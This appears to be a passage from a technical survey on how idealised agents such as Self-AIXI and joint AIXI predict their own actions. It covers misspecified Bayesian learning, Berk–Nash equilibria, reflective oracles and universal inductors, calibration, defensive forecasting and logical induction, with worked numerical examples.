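The same class works if the agent departs from "always left" at a time that depends on its percepts. Suppose a lamp turns red with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent plays right once, just after it first sees red. If it plays right at step n, the total loss is at most 2n × ln 2. As in the earlier example where the agent plays right at a random step, n is finite with probability 1 but has no upper limit, so absolute continuity holds without dominance.

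For forecasts of the entire future, absolute continuity is also necessary, as long as the self-model assigns positive probability to every finite history that can occur. Leike attributes this converse to Kalai and Lehrer. Forecasts of the near future require less. Suppose an agent breaks ties by playing left with probability r, where r is an incomputable number close to 0.7, and its class contains all computable policies. Its long-run frequency of left will be exactly r. Leike shows that a universal mixture assigns this event probability zero, so merging fails.

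The loss bound still helps. Subtracting the agent's own log loss from both sides and averaging over its actions gives

total divergence of ζ ≤ total divergence of π + ln (1/ω(π)),

where each divergence is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's policy, summed over steps. The class contains coins with every rational bias. One whose bias is within 0.001 of r has a divergence of at most about 0.000002 nats per step, and others come closer still. The self-model's average divergence per step therefore goes to zero. Leike calls the resulting property almost weak merging: the near-term forecasts are far off only in a vanishing fraction of steps. With discounting, this is enough for the average error in the agent's estimates of its own value to vanish too.

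Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, analyses a process that no hypothesis with a finite memory describes exactly. An agent would produce it by repeatedly tossing a coin, playing left once on heads and right twice on tails, so that every completed run of rights has an even length. Forecasting the next move requires knowing whether the current run is odd or even so far, and the run may be longer than any fixed memory. But long runs are rare, so hypotheses with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the true process. For a suitable prior over all finite memory lengths, Shalizi's results imply that the forecasting error goes to zero, even though every hypothesis is wrong.

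### When the self-model stays a fixed distance away

In other classes, every member differs from the agent's policy by at least some fixed amount. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between ζ's forecast of the next action and π_S's probabilities, after any history that the agent can reach. To bound the effect on values, imagine two futures that unfold side by side in ξ, one with π_S's actions and one with ζ's, and let them match as often as possible. While they match, the next actions differ with probability at most ε. If they first differ k steps ahead, only the rewards from then on can differ, and these are worth at most γᵏ. Hence

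|V^{π_S}(h) − V^ζ(h)| ≤ ε + ε(1 − ε)γ + ε(1 − ε)²γ² + … = ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and 0.50 for γ = 0.99. Catt and colleagues' bound, the distance between the entire futures, would not help here. For example, two coins with slightly different biases have different long-run frequencies, so the distance between their entire futures is 1, the maximum.

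The new bound can be exact. Suppose a world gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent first plays the wrong action, and 0 from then on. The agent never plays the wrong action, but every policy in its class does so with probability 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the true value of staying in this world is 1, but its value under the self-model's forecasts is only 0.50. If the agent had a safe alternative worth 0.6 at the start, it would take that alternative and lose 0.4.

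More experience does not remove the error, because Bayes' rule only moves weight among the members of the class, and all of them contain the same error. After a million correct actions, the self-model still assigns a 1 per cent chance to the next action being wrong. Its log loss is only 0.01 nats per step, so a small loss can accompany a large error in value.

With this bound, the earlier convergence proof gives a weaker result. It previously showed that the agent's possible gain from departing from its self-model for a single step goes to zero, and now it shows only that this gain is at most ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, and if the off-policy condition holds, the full gap to AIXI's value is at most about 18 times that bound. This limits the gap to 0.18 for ε = 0.001, but for ε = 0.01 the limit is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

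### Settling on the least bad policy

If no member of the class matches the agent's policy, the weights may still converge. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions they concentrate on a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a simple case in which observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, there are finitely many outcomes and hypotheses, and every hypothesis gives every outcome a positive probability. The weights then concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution.

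For example, suppose an agent's actions all tie, and it plays left with probability 0.7 at every step, independently of the past. Its class contains the two candidates from the start, weighted equally: "mostly left", which plays left with probability 0.9, and "coin", which does so with probability 0.5. The divergence from the agent's policy is 0.154 nats per step for "mostly left" and 0.082 for "coin". The log odds in favour of "coin" are a sum of independent terms averaging about 0.071, so by the law of large numbers they grow steadily. After 100 steps, the typical odds are over a thousand to one.

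The self-model's first forecast of left is 0.7, as before, which is exactly right here. As evidence accumulates, the forecast moves to 0.5 and stays there. Bayes' rule compares the candidates as explanations of the entire run, and neither explains it as well as choosing again between the two at every step would.

Bervoets and colleagues show that slower learning avoids this. Their learner moves its weights only a fraction of the way towards the Bayesian result, and that fraction shrinks over time (for example, 1/n at step n). Its forecasts then converge to those of the best mixture of the candidates, which here is 0.7. However, the theorem requires independent observations, and the log-loss bound above relies on exact Bayesian updating.

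The weights may also fail to converge. Suppose the agent plays left with probability 0.5 and the two candidates assign left probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Both fit equally well, and each action multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5. After 10,000 steps, one candidate is typically ahead by a factor of about 10¹⁷, but the lead will still change infinitely often. The forecast is therefore nearly always close to 0.4 or 0.6 but never settles on either. Berk also gave an example in which the weights do not converge.

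Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, later proved a similar result for infinite-dimensional classes, but still for independent observations. Shalizi allowed observations to depend on the past in complicated ways. His main condition is that each hypothesis's average log loss per step, relative to the truth, converges to a fixed number. The prior must also not give too much weight to hypotheses whose average converges slowly. He warns about hypotheses that predict the data seen so far will repeat forever. Each fits the past perfectly and soon fails, but new ones can keep replacing the old, so the weight might never shift to the hypotheses that do best in the long run.

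### When the actions depend on the weights

Self-AIXI's actions depend on its self-model, and therefore on the current weights. How well a candidate fits depends on those actions, so there may be no fixed distribution for the weights to approach.

In the L/R choice, for example, R gives a reward of 0.55 each round, and L gives 1 if the agent then plays g and 0 if it plays b. The agent cares only about the current round, so after L it always plays g. Its policy class contains two policies that start with equal weight. "Cautious" plays L with probability 0.1 and then g with probability 0.8. "Careless" plays L with probability 0.9 and then g with probability 0.4. Each R multiplies the odds in favour of "cautious" by 9, and each L followed by g multiplies them by 2/9.

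| Round | Odds of "cautious" to "careless" | Forecast of g after L | Agent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | R |
| 2 | 9 | 0.60 | L, then g |
| 3 | 2 | 0.47 | R |
| 4 | 18 | 0.67 | L, then g |
| 5 | 4 | 0.52 | R |
| 6 | 36 | 0.72 | L, then g |
| 7 | 8 | 0.59 | L, then g |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.47 | R |

When the agent plays R, it gets evidence for "cautious", which makes L look better, and when it plays L, it gets evidence for "careless", which makes R look better. The odds never stop moving between about 1.2 and 49, and the agent keeps playing L in about 59 per cent of rounds. On average, it earns 0.18 less per round than the 1 it would earn by always playing L.

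If the candidates play L with the opposite probabilities, the feedback reverses. "Bold" plays L with probability 0.9 and then g with probability 0.8, and "timid" plays L with probability 0.1 and then g with probability 0.4. With equal weights, the agent plays L, which is evidence for "bold", so it keeps playing L. But if the weight on "bold" starts below 1/16, the forecast probability of g after L is below 0.55. The agent then plays R, which is evidence for "timid", so it keeps playing R forever. In both cases, the weights settle on the candidate that better fits the behaviour the weights caused.

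Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, found the same two patterns in learners with wrong models of the world. Their learner has two models of the rewards from two actions. At each step it draws one model at random, according to the current weights, and takes the action that is best under that model. If each model's best action produces evidence for that model, the learner eventually settles on one model, and chance early observations influence which. If each action instead produces evidence against the model that recommends it, the weights fluctuate forever. In a third case, one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, and the learner settles on that model.

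Dai and colleagues give the example of a monopolist who is wrong about how strongly demand responds to price. A monopolist who underestimates the response may switch between a high and a low price forever, while one who overestimates it eventually keeps to a single price. They argue that the pattern depends on which model each action's data favour, and not on the exact decision rule, as long as the rule gives every action some probability. Self-AIXI does not meet that condition, so their theorems do not cover it, although the L/R examples work by the same mechanism. Dai and colleagues also argue that continued fluctuation among all the models becomes less likely as the number of models grows, so a large class will usually shrink to one model or a few.

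Economists describe the settled outcomes as Berk–Nash equilibria, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs give weight only to the models that best fit the data those actions produce. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that the fit does not have to be perfect. The agent that plays R forever because it believes in "timid" is in such an equilibrium if we treat its own later action as a consequence to be predicted. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) cites a proof that learning can converge only to a stricter, "uniform" type of Berk–Nash equilibrium, and narrows the possible limits further for a continuum of models.

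The agent that alternates between L and R never reaches an equilibrium in which it always makes the same choice. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems with mistaken world-models using a broader concept from Esponda and Pouzo, Berk–Nash rationalizability. To apply it, one starts with all the actions, removes any that are not optimal under any model that best fits data from the remaining actions, and repeats this until no more can be removed. If the learner's beliefs concentrate on the models that best fit the data from its own past actions, every action it keeps returning to survives. In the cycling example, both L and R survive because data from L alone make R the best choice and data from R alone make L the best choice. The concept therefore allows the cycle but does not determine how often the agent plays each action.

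## What changes when one model predicts both actions and percepts?

An agent with separate models for actions and percepts can learn how the world responds to its actions even if it cannot predict them. A joint model may lose this ability, because it also treats every action as evidence about the environment. Under the ordinary universal prior, some action sequences stop a joint model from learning even a trivial environment, although nobody has shown that an agent would choose them. Reflective oracles prevent this failure for every action sequence, and they also allow a model class that contains the agent and its environment together.

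### How an action can mislead a joint model

Meulemans and colleagues call each hypothesis of a joint model a universe. A universe λ is a single probability distribution over whole histories, so it forecasts the next action as well as the next percept. The joint model ρ is the weighted average of the universes in its class, and it updates their weights twice per step:

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

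w(λ | hae) = w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha) / ρ(e | ha).

Self-AIXI also updates on both actions and percepts, but it uses a separate set of weights for each. When one model predicts both, updating on an action changes the weights that the model then uses to predict the percept.

One can split any universe into a policy and an environment. If the class contains every combination of policy and environment, and each combination's weight is its policy's weight times its environment's weight, the joint model gives the same forecasts as two separate models. Otherwise the forecasts can differ greatly.

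Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever the agent does, and the agent always plays right. The class contains two universes of equal weight. In universe A, the agent plays left with probability 0.9 and gets the reward with probability 0.8. In universe B, the agent plays left with probability 0.1 and gets the reward with probability 0.5.

Universe A has the correct environment, so the percepts favour it by an average of 0.19 nats per step. But each "right" action favours universe B by ln 9, or 2.20 nats, so the weight moves to B and the joint model forecasts a reward with probability 0.5 forever. A separate world-model with the same two environments would settle on 0.8.

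The class lacks a universe that combines the agent's real policy with the real environment. The merging theorem for joint models requires ρ to dominate that combination, so when the agent's policy is unmodelled, the guarantee is lost for percepts as well as actions.

An agent can also benefit from treating its actions as evidence. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and therefore choose to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues define equilibria that allow for such beliefs, and prove that agents whose joint models have a grain of truth come to play them approximately.

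### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct joint version of AIXI. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior to model the entire sequence of alternating actions and percepts. It then plans optimally using the prior's prediction of each percept given the history and the action.

This planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class, so the agent's actions come from outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about such actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

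In their test environment, the percept is a reward that copies the agent's action, which is either 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint model never becomes reliably confident in this pattern. At infinitely many steps, it gives the correct percept a probability that is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts, given the actions, therefore falls to zero. AIXI's separate world-model keeps that probability above a fixed positive number because the copying environment has positive weight in its class.

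Wyeth and Hutter derive this from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. Kusum describes the construction as using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the unconstrained bits, here the actions, so that the forecast of the copy is repeatedly too low. The actions have to be incomputable, because if a program could print them, another program could print the whole history, and Solomonoff's prior would come to predict it.

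The result is surprising because Solomonoff's prior dominates the mixture that pairs every lower semicomputable policy with every lower semicomputable environment. A short derivation shows why this does not help. Write the probability that a model gives to a history as A · E, where A is the product of its action forecasts and E the product of its percept forecasts. Dominance then says that

A_joint · E_joint ≥ c · A_separate · E_separate

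for some fixed c > 0. In the copying environment, E_separate stays above a positive number. So E_joint can only fall to zero if A_joint becomes larger than A_separate by an ever-growing factor. The joint model fails on the percepts only along sequences where it predicts the actions far better, in total, than the separate self-model does.

*Normalizing* Solomonoff's prior restores learning in some environments. This means rescaling its forecasts so that they add up to 1, which removes any probability that it reserves for the history ending. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that the normalized prior learns every computable rule that fixes certain bits of a sequence, however the other bits arise. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that if a deterministic environment in the class never stops producing percepts, the probability that the normalized prior gives to the actual percept tends to 1, whatever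 the actions.

Together, the two theorems show that in the copying environment the joint model's lasting error is to assign probability to the history ending, rather than to the wrong percept. Suppose that late in the history the model gives the copied percept probability 0.6 and the wrong percept 0.001. The remaining 0.399 is the probability that the history ends. Normalizing removes that possibility and raises the copied percept's probability to 0.998.

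Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments with random percepts, but leave the question open. Another limit is that the normalized prior lies outside the class it dominates.

They mention another mixture that keeps each joint hypothesis's percept forecasts but updates the hypotheses' weights using only percepts. In the earlier example, this would shift the weight to universe A. The mixture dominates AIXI's world-model, so it learns the copying rule too. Solomonoff's prior is one of the mixture's hypotheses, so the original joint model remains one of the candidates. However, even when a joint hypothesis is lower semicomputable, its percept forecasts may not be, so this mixture may be harder to approximate than AIXI's world-model.

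### Would the agent ever choose the bad actions?

The negative theorem applies to action sequences that an adversary picks. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that it may never produce a harmful sequence. When they wrote in April 2025, nobody had shown that it ever produces one, or that it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

The copying environment gives some reason to doubt that the failure would occur there. Playing 1 always earns a reward of 1. If joint AIXI settled on playing 1 forever, a program could print its history, and the joint model would learn to predict it. A harmful sequence has to be incomputable, so the agent would have to play 0, and give up the reward, infinitely often. This does not rule out the failure, because an agent with a bad world-model might play that way, and agents can make incomputable moves, as the unrewarded Self-AIXI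 agent did.

So the theorem removes a guarantee but doesn't show that the agent fails. A proof that joint AIXI works has to use some fact about how the agent chooses its actions, while a proof that AIXI's world-model works does not.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of a history

An environment is a rule for the percepts in a history, but not for the actions. Kusum studies such rules, called incomplete models, and proves that the dominating predictor of the reflective class learns them even if the rest of the sequence is arbitrary.

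The proof compares the predictor, R, with a hypothesis that borrows most of R's forecasts. For the copying environment, it has four steps:

1. Define a hypothesis C that forecasts every action exactly as R does, but is certain that each percept will copy the action before it.
2. A program can compute C from R's forecasts, so C belongs to the reflective class.
3. R therefore dominates C. On every sequence, R's total log loss exceeds C's by at most a fixed bound B. This bound is ln 2 times the length in bits of a program for the copying rule, plus a constant.
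4. R and C have the same loss on every action, so these losses cancel. C has no loss on the percepts, so R's total loss on the percepts is at most B.

The start of one run might look like this:

| Symbol | R's forecast of it | C's forecast of it | Extra loss of R, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Percept 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Action 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Percept 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.22 |
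| Action 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Percept 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

If B is 50 × ln 2, or about 35 nats, R can give the copied percept a probability of one half or less on at most 50 occasions. This limit holds however the actions are chosen, even if no program could choose them.

Solomonoff's prior fails at the second step, because the hypothesis C that one builds from its forecasts lies outside its class.

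A rule may also give only a range for the probability of the next symbol. The comparison hypothesis moves R's forecast to the nearest point of the range, or leaves it unchanged if it is already inside. Suppose the rule puts the probability of a 1 between 0.7 and 0.9, the true probability is 0.8, and R forecasts 0.5. The comparison hypothesis forecasts 0.7, and its log loss is on average 0.167 nats lower than R's. R cannot keep having this much excess loss, because the expected total excess is at most B.

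More generally, if R's forecast is a distance d outside the range, the comparison hypothesis gains at least 2d² nats on average, wherever in the range the true probability lies. Adding these gains over all time gives

2 · E[ d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … ] ≤ B.

The distance therefore goes to zero with probability 1. If B is 35 nats, R's forecast should be more than 0.1 outside the range at most about 1,730 times on average.

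When the range shrinks to a single number, the rule is an ordinary random rule. A reflective joint model can therefore learn the percept probabilities of a computable random environment, even if the agent's policy is not in the class. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the normalized version of Solomonoff's prior can do the same. Kusum's proof does not resolve that question, because it depends on the closure of the reflective class.

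Kusum extends the theorem to events that involve the next m symbols, with a bound roughly m times as large. In the copying environment, one such event is that each of the next ten percepts matches the action before it. R learns to assign this event a high probability even if it can't predict the actions.

### What the joint model can still say about the actions

The same method limits how badly R can forecast the actions. Suppose R keeps giving left a probability of 0.6, and the agent plays left on 80 per cent of those occasions. A hypothesis that copies R but raises each 0.6 to 0.7 would gain an average of 0.066 nats over R per occasion. If dominance limits the total gain to 35 nats, this pattern can last for only about 530 occasions.

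Kusum proves in this way that R is *calibrated* on every sequence. Calibration concerns the occasions on which R's forecast of a 1 falls in a given range, with less weight on forecasts near the ends of the range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range. Kusum proves this for all symbols together, but the argument also works for actions alone, since we can choose a comparison hypothesis that adjusts only the action forecasts.

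So even an agent whose policy lies outside the reflective class has a calibrated self-model. Calibration is much weaker than merging, however. If no program with the oracle can find a pattern in the agent's actions, R may do no better than assign each action probability one half, and that forecast is calibrated if the agent plays both actions equally often.

As with a separate world-model, none of these results covers actions that the agent does not take.

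### Approximate models and the agent's choice of where to err

R is an ideal predictor, but a practical agent would plan with an approximation of it. The agent's actions would then also determine which of the approximation's errors it encounters. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) calculates how harmful this can be for agents that keep the policy separate from the world-model.

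Training consists of episodes of fixed length, in which a behaviour policy chooses the actions. The learned model's expected log loss per episode exceeds that of the ideal universal mixture by at most η bits. A different policy then uses the model. Let κ be the largest factor by which this second policy is more likely than the behaviour policy to reach any given history and action. If the true environment has a shortest program of K bits, the learned model's expected total squared error is at most

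2 ln 2 · (K + κ · η · 2^K).

The first term is the usual loss from learning, which the ideal mixture has as well. The second can be large even when η is tiny. With K = 10 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 15 if the two policies coincide (κ = 1) and about 156 if κ = 100. An environment and an action may each be rare in training, and the two factors multiply.

Suwandi also proves a matching lower bound, using two simple policies. Both play s until the percepts form one of a set of signature strings. The behaviour policy then makes a single random choice, playing r for the rest of the episode with probability ε, while the second policy always plays r from then on. The true environment emits a signature that no short program can print, and then only zeros.

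The faulty model agrees with the ideal mixture, except that after this signature it forecasts a fair coin for as long as the agent plays r. Suppose the mixture gives the signature a probability of 1/1000 and ε is 0.01. Then only one training episode in 100,000 reaches the faulty forecasts, so even 1,000 such forecasts in that episode add at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. But the second policy is certain to reach them in the true environment, and each has a squared error of one half.

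Within a single universal mixture, infinitely many computable environments have an excess error of this order, so the general bound can be improved only in its constants. Making the learned model computable does not help, although Suwandi's construction picks a different computable model for each environment and episode length. The two factors do not always multiply, since only κ matters if nothing in the history could have identified the environment before any of the forecasts.

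Suwandi does not address self-prediction, but warns that training one model on whole transcripts of actions and percepts does not by itself guarantee a small η. For example, whoever chose the training actions may have known facts about the environment that the transcript omits. The actions then carry information that a separate world-model would ignore, so even the upper bound needs a further argument for a joint model.

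### A universal inductor that answers questions about itself

Kusum's theorems ensure that the percept forecasts remain accurate even when the actions are arbitrary. For the action forecasts to be accurate too, the class should contain the universe that the agent and its environment form together. Meulemans and colleagues construct two such classes, one by extending ordinary reflective oracles to programs that generate whole histories, and the other by using a new object, the *reflective universal inductor*.

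The construction starts with programs that print histories bit by bit and may query an oracle. Each program M has a positive prior weight w_M, which another program can approximate from below. If λ_M(h) is the probability that M's output starts with h, the joint model and its forecast of the next bit b are

ρ(h) = Σ_M w_M λ_M(h), ρ(b | h) = ρ(hb) / ρ(h).

A query to the oracle consists of a history h, a bit b and a threshold p. The oracle must answer 1 if ρ(b | h) is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If ρ(b | h) equals p, the oracle may answer at random with any fixed probability. When an oracle meets these conditions, ρ is a reflective universal inductor. The programs' outputs depend on the oracle's answers, ρ depends on the outputs, and the correct answers depend on ρ.

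Suppose that, in a small class, programs with total weight 0.3 play left on the first move, programs with weight 0.2 play right, and programs with weight 0.3 run forever. The remaining 0.2 belongs to a contrarian program, which queries whether the forecast of left is above 0.4, and plays right if the answer is 1 and left if it is 0. If the contrarian plays left with probability d, the forecast of left is 0.3 + 0.2d. The only consistent value is d = 0.5, which makes the forecast of left exactly 0.4 and the forecast of right 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that no move follows.

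An ordinary reflective oracle would have divided that last 0.3 between left and right in some arbitrary way. Meulemans and colleagues regard this as a conceptual drawback, since the oracle's choice has nothing to do with how simple the programs are. They add that it matters little to someone who only wants to predict environments that never get stuck. The inductor avoids it and stays closer to Solomonoff's original, but it is more restrictive in other respects:

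| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query concerns | The output of any program | The forecasts of one mixture |
| Probability that a program runs forever | Shared out among the possible outputs | Left out of the forecasts |
| Priors that agents can use | Many different ones | The one that defines the oracle |
| Oracle calls for each output bit | Unlimited | Limited to a number fixed before the first call |
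| Agents that the theorems place in the class | Exact planners with unlimited horizons | Approximate planners with finite horizons |

### Why the inductor exists

The existence proof again uses the Kakutani–Fan theorem. A candidate now consists of the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query and a forecast for each bit after each history. The set-valued map replaces the answer probabilities with any that agree with the old forecasts, and the forecasts with those of the mixture whose programs use the old answer probabilities. The theorem gives a fixed point, which is a candidate that the map can send to itself. Its answer probabilities and forecasts agree, so it gives a reflective universal inductor.

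Most of the theorem's conditions are easy to check. The difficult one requires the mixture's forecasts to change continuously with the oracle's answers, which can fail if the number of calls is unlimited. Consider a program that makes one query after another and prints a bit as soon as it gets the answer 1. Suppose each of its first n queries has probability 1/n of getting that answer, and all later ones have probability 0. For large n, the program prints its bit with probability about 0.63. But as n grows, each query's probability of getting a 1 goes to zero, so in the limit the program's probability of printing jumps to 0.

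Meulemans and colleagues rule this out by requiring every program, for each bit, to fix a maximum number of calls before making the first one. With at most 20 calls, for instance, the program above would print its bit with probability at most 20/n, which goes smoothly to zero as n grows. The maximum may depend on coin tosses, so it can be arbitrarily large. But for any desired precision, finitely many possible computations account for the probability that a program prints a given string. Each involves finitely many answers, so this probability changes continuously.

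The proof for ordinary reflective oracles needed no such limit, because it checked programs one step at a time and allowed any consistent guess about a program that runs forever. The inductor cannot allow every such guess, because a program that never prints its next bit must add nothing to the forecast.

### Putting the agent inside the universe

The limit on queries determines which agents fit. An agent can use binary search to find any forecast of ρ to a chosen precision, in a number of queries it can calculate beforehand. It can therefore plan k steps ahead, rely on its self-model after that, and choose an action whose value is within ε of the best. Comparing two nearly equal values exactly could take arbitrarily many queries, so the theorem covers only approximate planners.

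If programs of the permitted kind can also run the environment, the agent and the environment together form a universe in the class. The joint model gives this universe positive prior weight, so its forecasts of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. In the first example of this section, the class would then include the missing universe, in which the agent plays right and the reward comes with probability 0.8.

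Meulemans and colleagues also let the horizon k grow without limit while ε shrinks to zero. The agent's policy then approaches the best response to its own world-model, even without the off-policy condition. The self-model affects only the value beyond the horizon, which counts for at most γᵏ, or about 0.005 when γ = 0.9 and k = 50. As k grows, the self-model matters less to the agent's plans, and the agent loses the reduction in search that motivated Self-AIXI. Its actions still shift the weights of the universes, though, and the resulting policy is best only by the agent's own estimate.

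Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether each prior determines a unique inductor, but some priors do not. If the program in the small class played left when the oracle's answer was 1 and right when it was 0, the forecast of left could be 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and each would be consistent with the oracle's answers. The fixed-point argument extends this to a universal prior if the prior gives such a program enough weight. Two agents with the same program and prior could then make different but correct forecasts of their own first move.

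## Can a computable agent predict itself without a class that contains it?

A computable agent can rarely arrange for its policy class to contain its own policy. Suppose it averages over every policy that has a 20-bit program and uses at most 1,000 computing steps per action. Running all the policies takes about a billion steps, so none of them can predict the agent by simulating it. One might match the agent through a shortcut, but nothing guarantees that. Other forecasting methods, which do not look for the right policy, guarantee only that their forecasts are right on average, or that no efficient betting strategy can profit from their errors without limit.

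### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. For example, if a calibrated self-model gives probability 0.7 to the agent playing left on each of 100 occasions, the agent plays left on about 70 of them. Calibration depends only on forecasts and outcomes, so it can be defined without a policy class.

No deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence, because the contrarian agent from the diagonal argument plays left exactly when the forecast of left is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. More computing power does not help the forecaster, because the agent only has to see the forecast before it acts, as a self-predictive agent does. This is why the calibration property that Kusum proved for reflective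 oracles has to give less weight to forecasts near the ends of each range.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this defeat by drawing its forecasts at random. The agent may know the probability of each possible forecast, but it has to act without seeing the one drawn.

A simple version of the method divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into ten ranges and records how far the number of lefts has strayed outside each. Suppose that after forecasts of 0.45, the agent has played left 3 more times than the top of that range, 0.5, allows. After forecasts of 0.55, it has played left 1 time fewer than the bottom of that range, also 0.5, requires. The forecaster now announces 0.45 with probability 1/4 and 0.55 with probability 3/4. If the agent plays left, the first error grows by 0.5 if the forecast was 0.45, and the second shrinks by 0.5 if it was 0.55. Weighted by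 the sizes of the errors, the expected changes cancel, because 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. They also cancel if the agent plays right.

The sum of the squared errors therefore grows by at most about 1 per step on average. After 10,000 steps, a typical error is no more than about 100, or 1 per cent of the steps. If every range has an error, at least two neighbouring ranges have opposite errors, because the lowest range can't have too few lefts and the highest can't have too many.

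This guarantee restricts how an agent may use its self-model. The agent has to base its choice of action on the probabilities of the possible forecasts. If it reads which forecast was drawn before choosing, it can defeat the forecaster as before.

### Tests with gradual edges

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster (2004) kept the forecasts deterministic and weakened the test. Their version of calibration gives nearly equal forecasts nearly equal weights. Suppose a forecaster facing the contrarian agent alternates between 0.499 and 0.501. The agent chooses left after every 0.499 and right after every 0.501. A test with a sharp boundary at 0.5 shows a large error in both groups, but a test whose weights change gradually combines the groups, and left follows forecasts of about 0.5 half the time.

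Kakade and Foster applied this to repeated games in which all players respond to the same public forecast. They proved that the overall frequencies of play approach an average of Nash equilibria. The public forecast coordinates the players much as a shared reflective oracle would, but an ordinary program can produce it.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer (2005) derived similar guarantees from betting, in a method they called defensive forecasting. Before each action, a bettor states how many tickets S(p) it will buy at every possible price p. A ticket pays 1 if the agent plays left, so the bettor gains S(p) · (x − p), where x is 1 for left and 0 for right. A negative S(p) means a sale. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always find a price at which the bettor cannot gain:

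- If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price.
- If S(p) is positive everywhere, it announces 1, because no ticket pays more than that.
- If S(p) is negative everywhere, it announces 0.

For example, if S(p) = 10 × (0.5 − p), the forecaster announces 0.5. But the forecaster has no safe price against a bettor who buys one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above. If the agent is contrarian, this bettor gains at least 0.5 per step.

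Betting can test for more than calibration. If an agent alternates between left and right, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated but useless. A bettor who buys on odd steps and sells on even ones would profit from it, so a forecaster who defends against that bettor has to learn the pattern. To defend against a list of bettors, the forecaster treats them as one fund and gives bettor k a share of 2⁻ᵏ. If the fund never grows and no bettor risks more than it has, bettor k can multiply its money by at most 2ᵏ. Prior weights limit a mixture's losses in the same way.

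| Guarantee | Forecast | What the agent may see before acting | Edges of the test | Possible on every sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | deterministic | the forecast | sharp | no |
| Foster and Vohra | random | only the probabilities of the forecasts | sharp | yes |
| Kakade and Foster; Vovk and co-authors | deterministic | the forecast | gradual | yes |

### Logical induction

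*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extended the betting approach to every sentence of a formal language that can describe computations. If an agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic computable world, "the program plays left at step n" is such a sentence. Running the program would show whether the sentence is true, but the forecaster has to give a probability before it has time to run the program.

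The forecaster in "Logical Induction" is a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A slow process publishes proofs over time. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains do not. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the published proofs have not yet excluded. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, a trader could buy a share each day and make unlimited profit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. An efficient trader computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must depend continuously on the prices.

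The market sets its prices in three steps:

1. It lists all efficient traders and combines their orders into those of a single trader. For each trader k and each budget b, it includes a copy that can't lose more than b, scaled down by 2^(−k−b).
2. It considers a map that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this continuous map. At those prices the combined trader makes no trades, except perhaps to buy at 1 or sell at 0, so it cannot gain.
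3. It searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, whichever sentences are true.

The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below 1. The possible losses of all the scaled copies add up to at most 2, so trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with a budget of 5, this is about 98,000. The limit is finite but very large for traders far down the list.

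The search in the third step always ends because it only needs to find prices close to the fixed point. This market is an ordinary program, unlike a reflective oracle, which has to be exactly consistent and is at best limit-computable.

### Forecasts about the market's own prices

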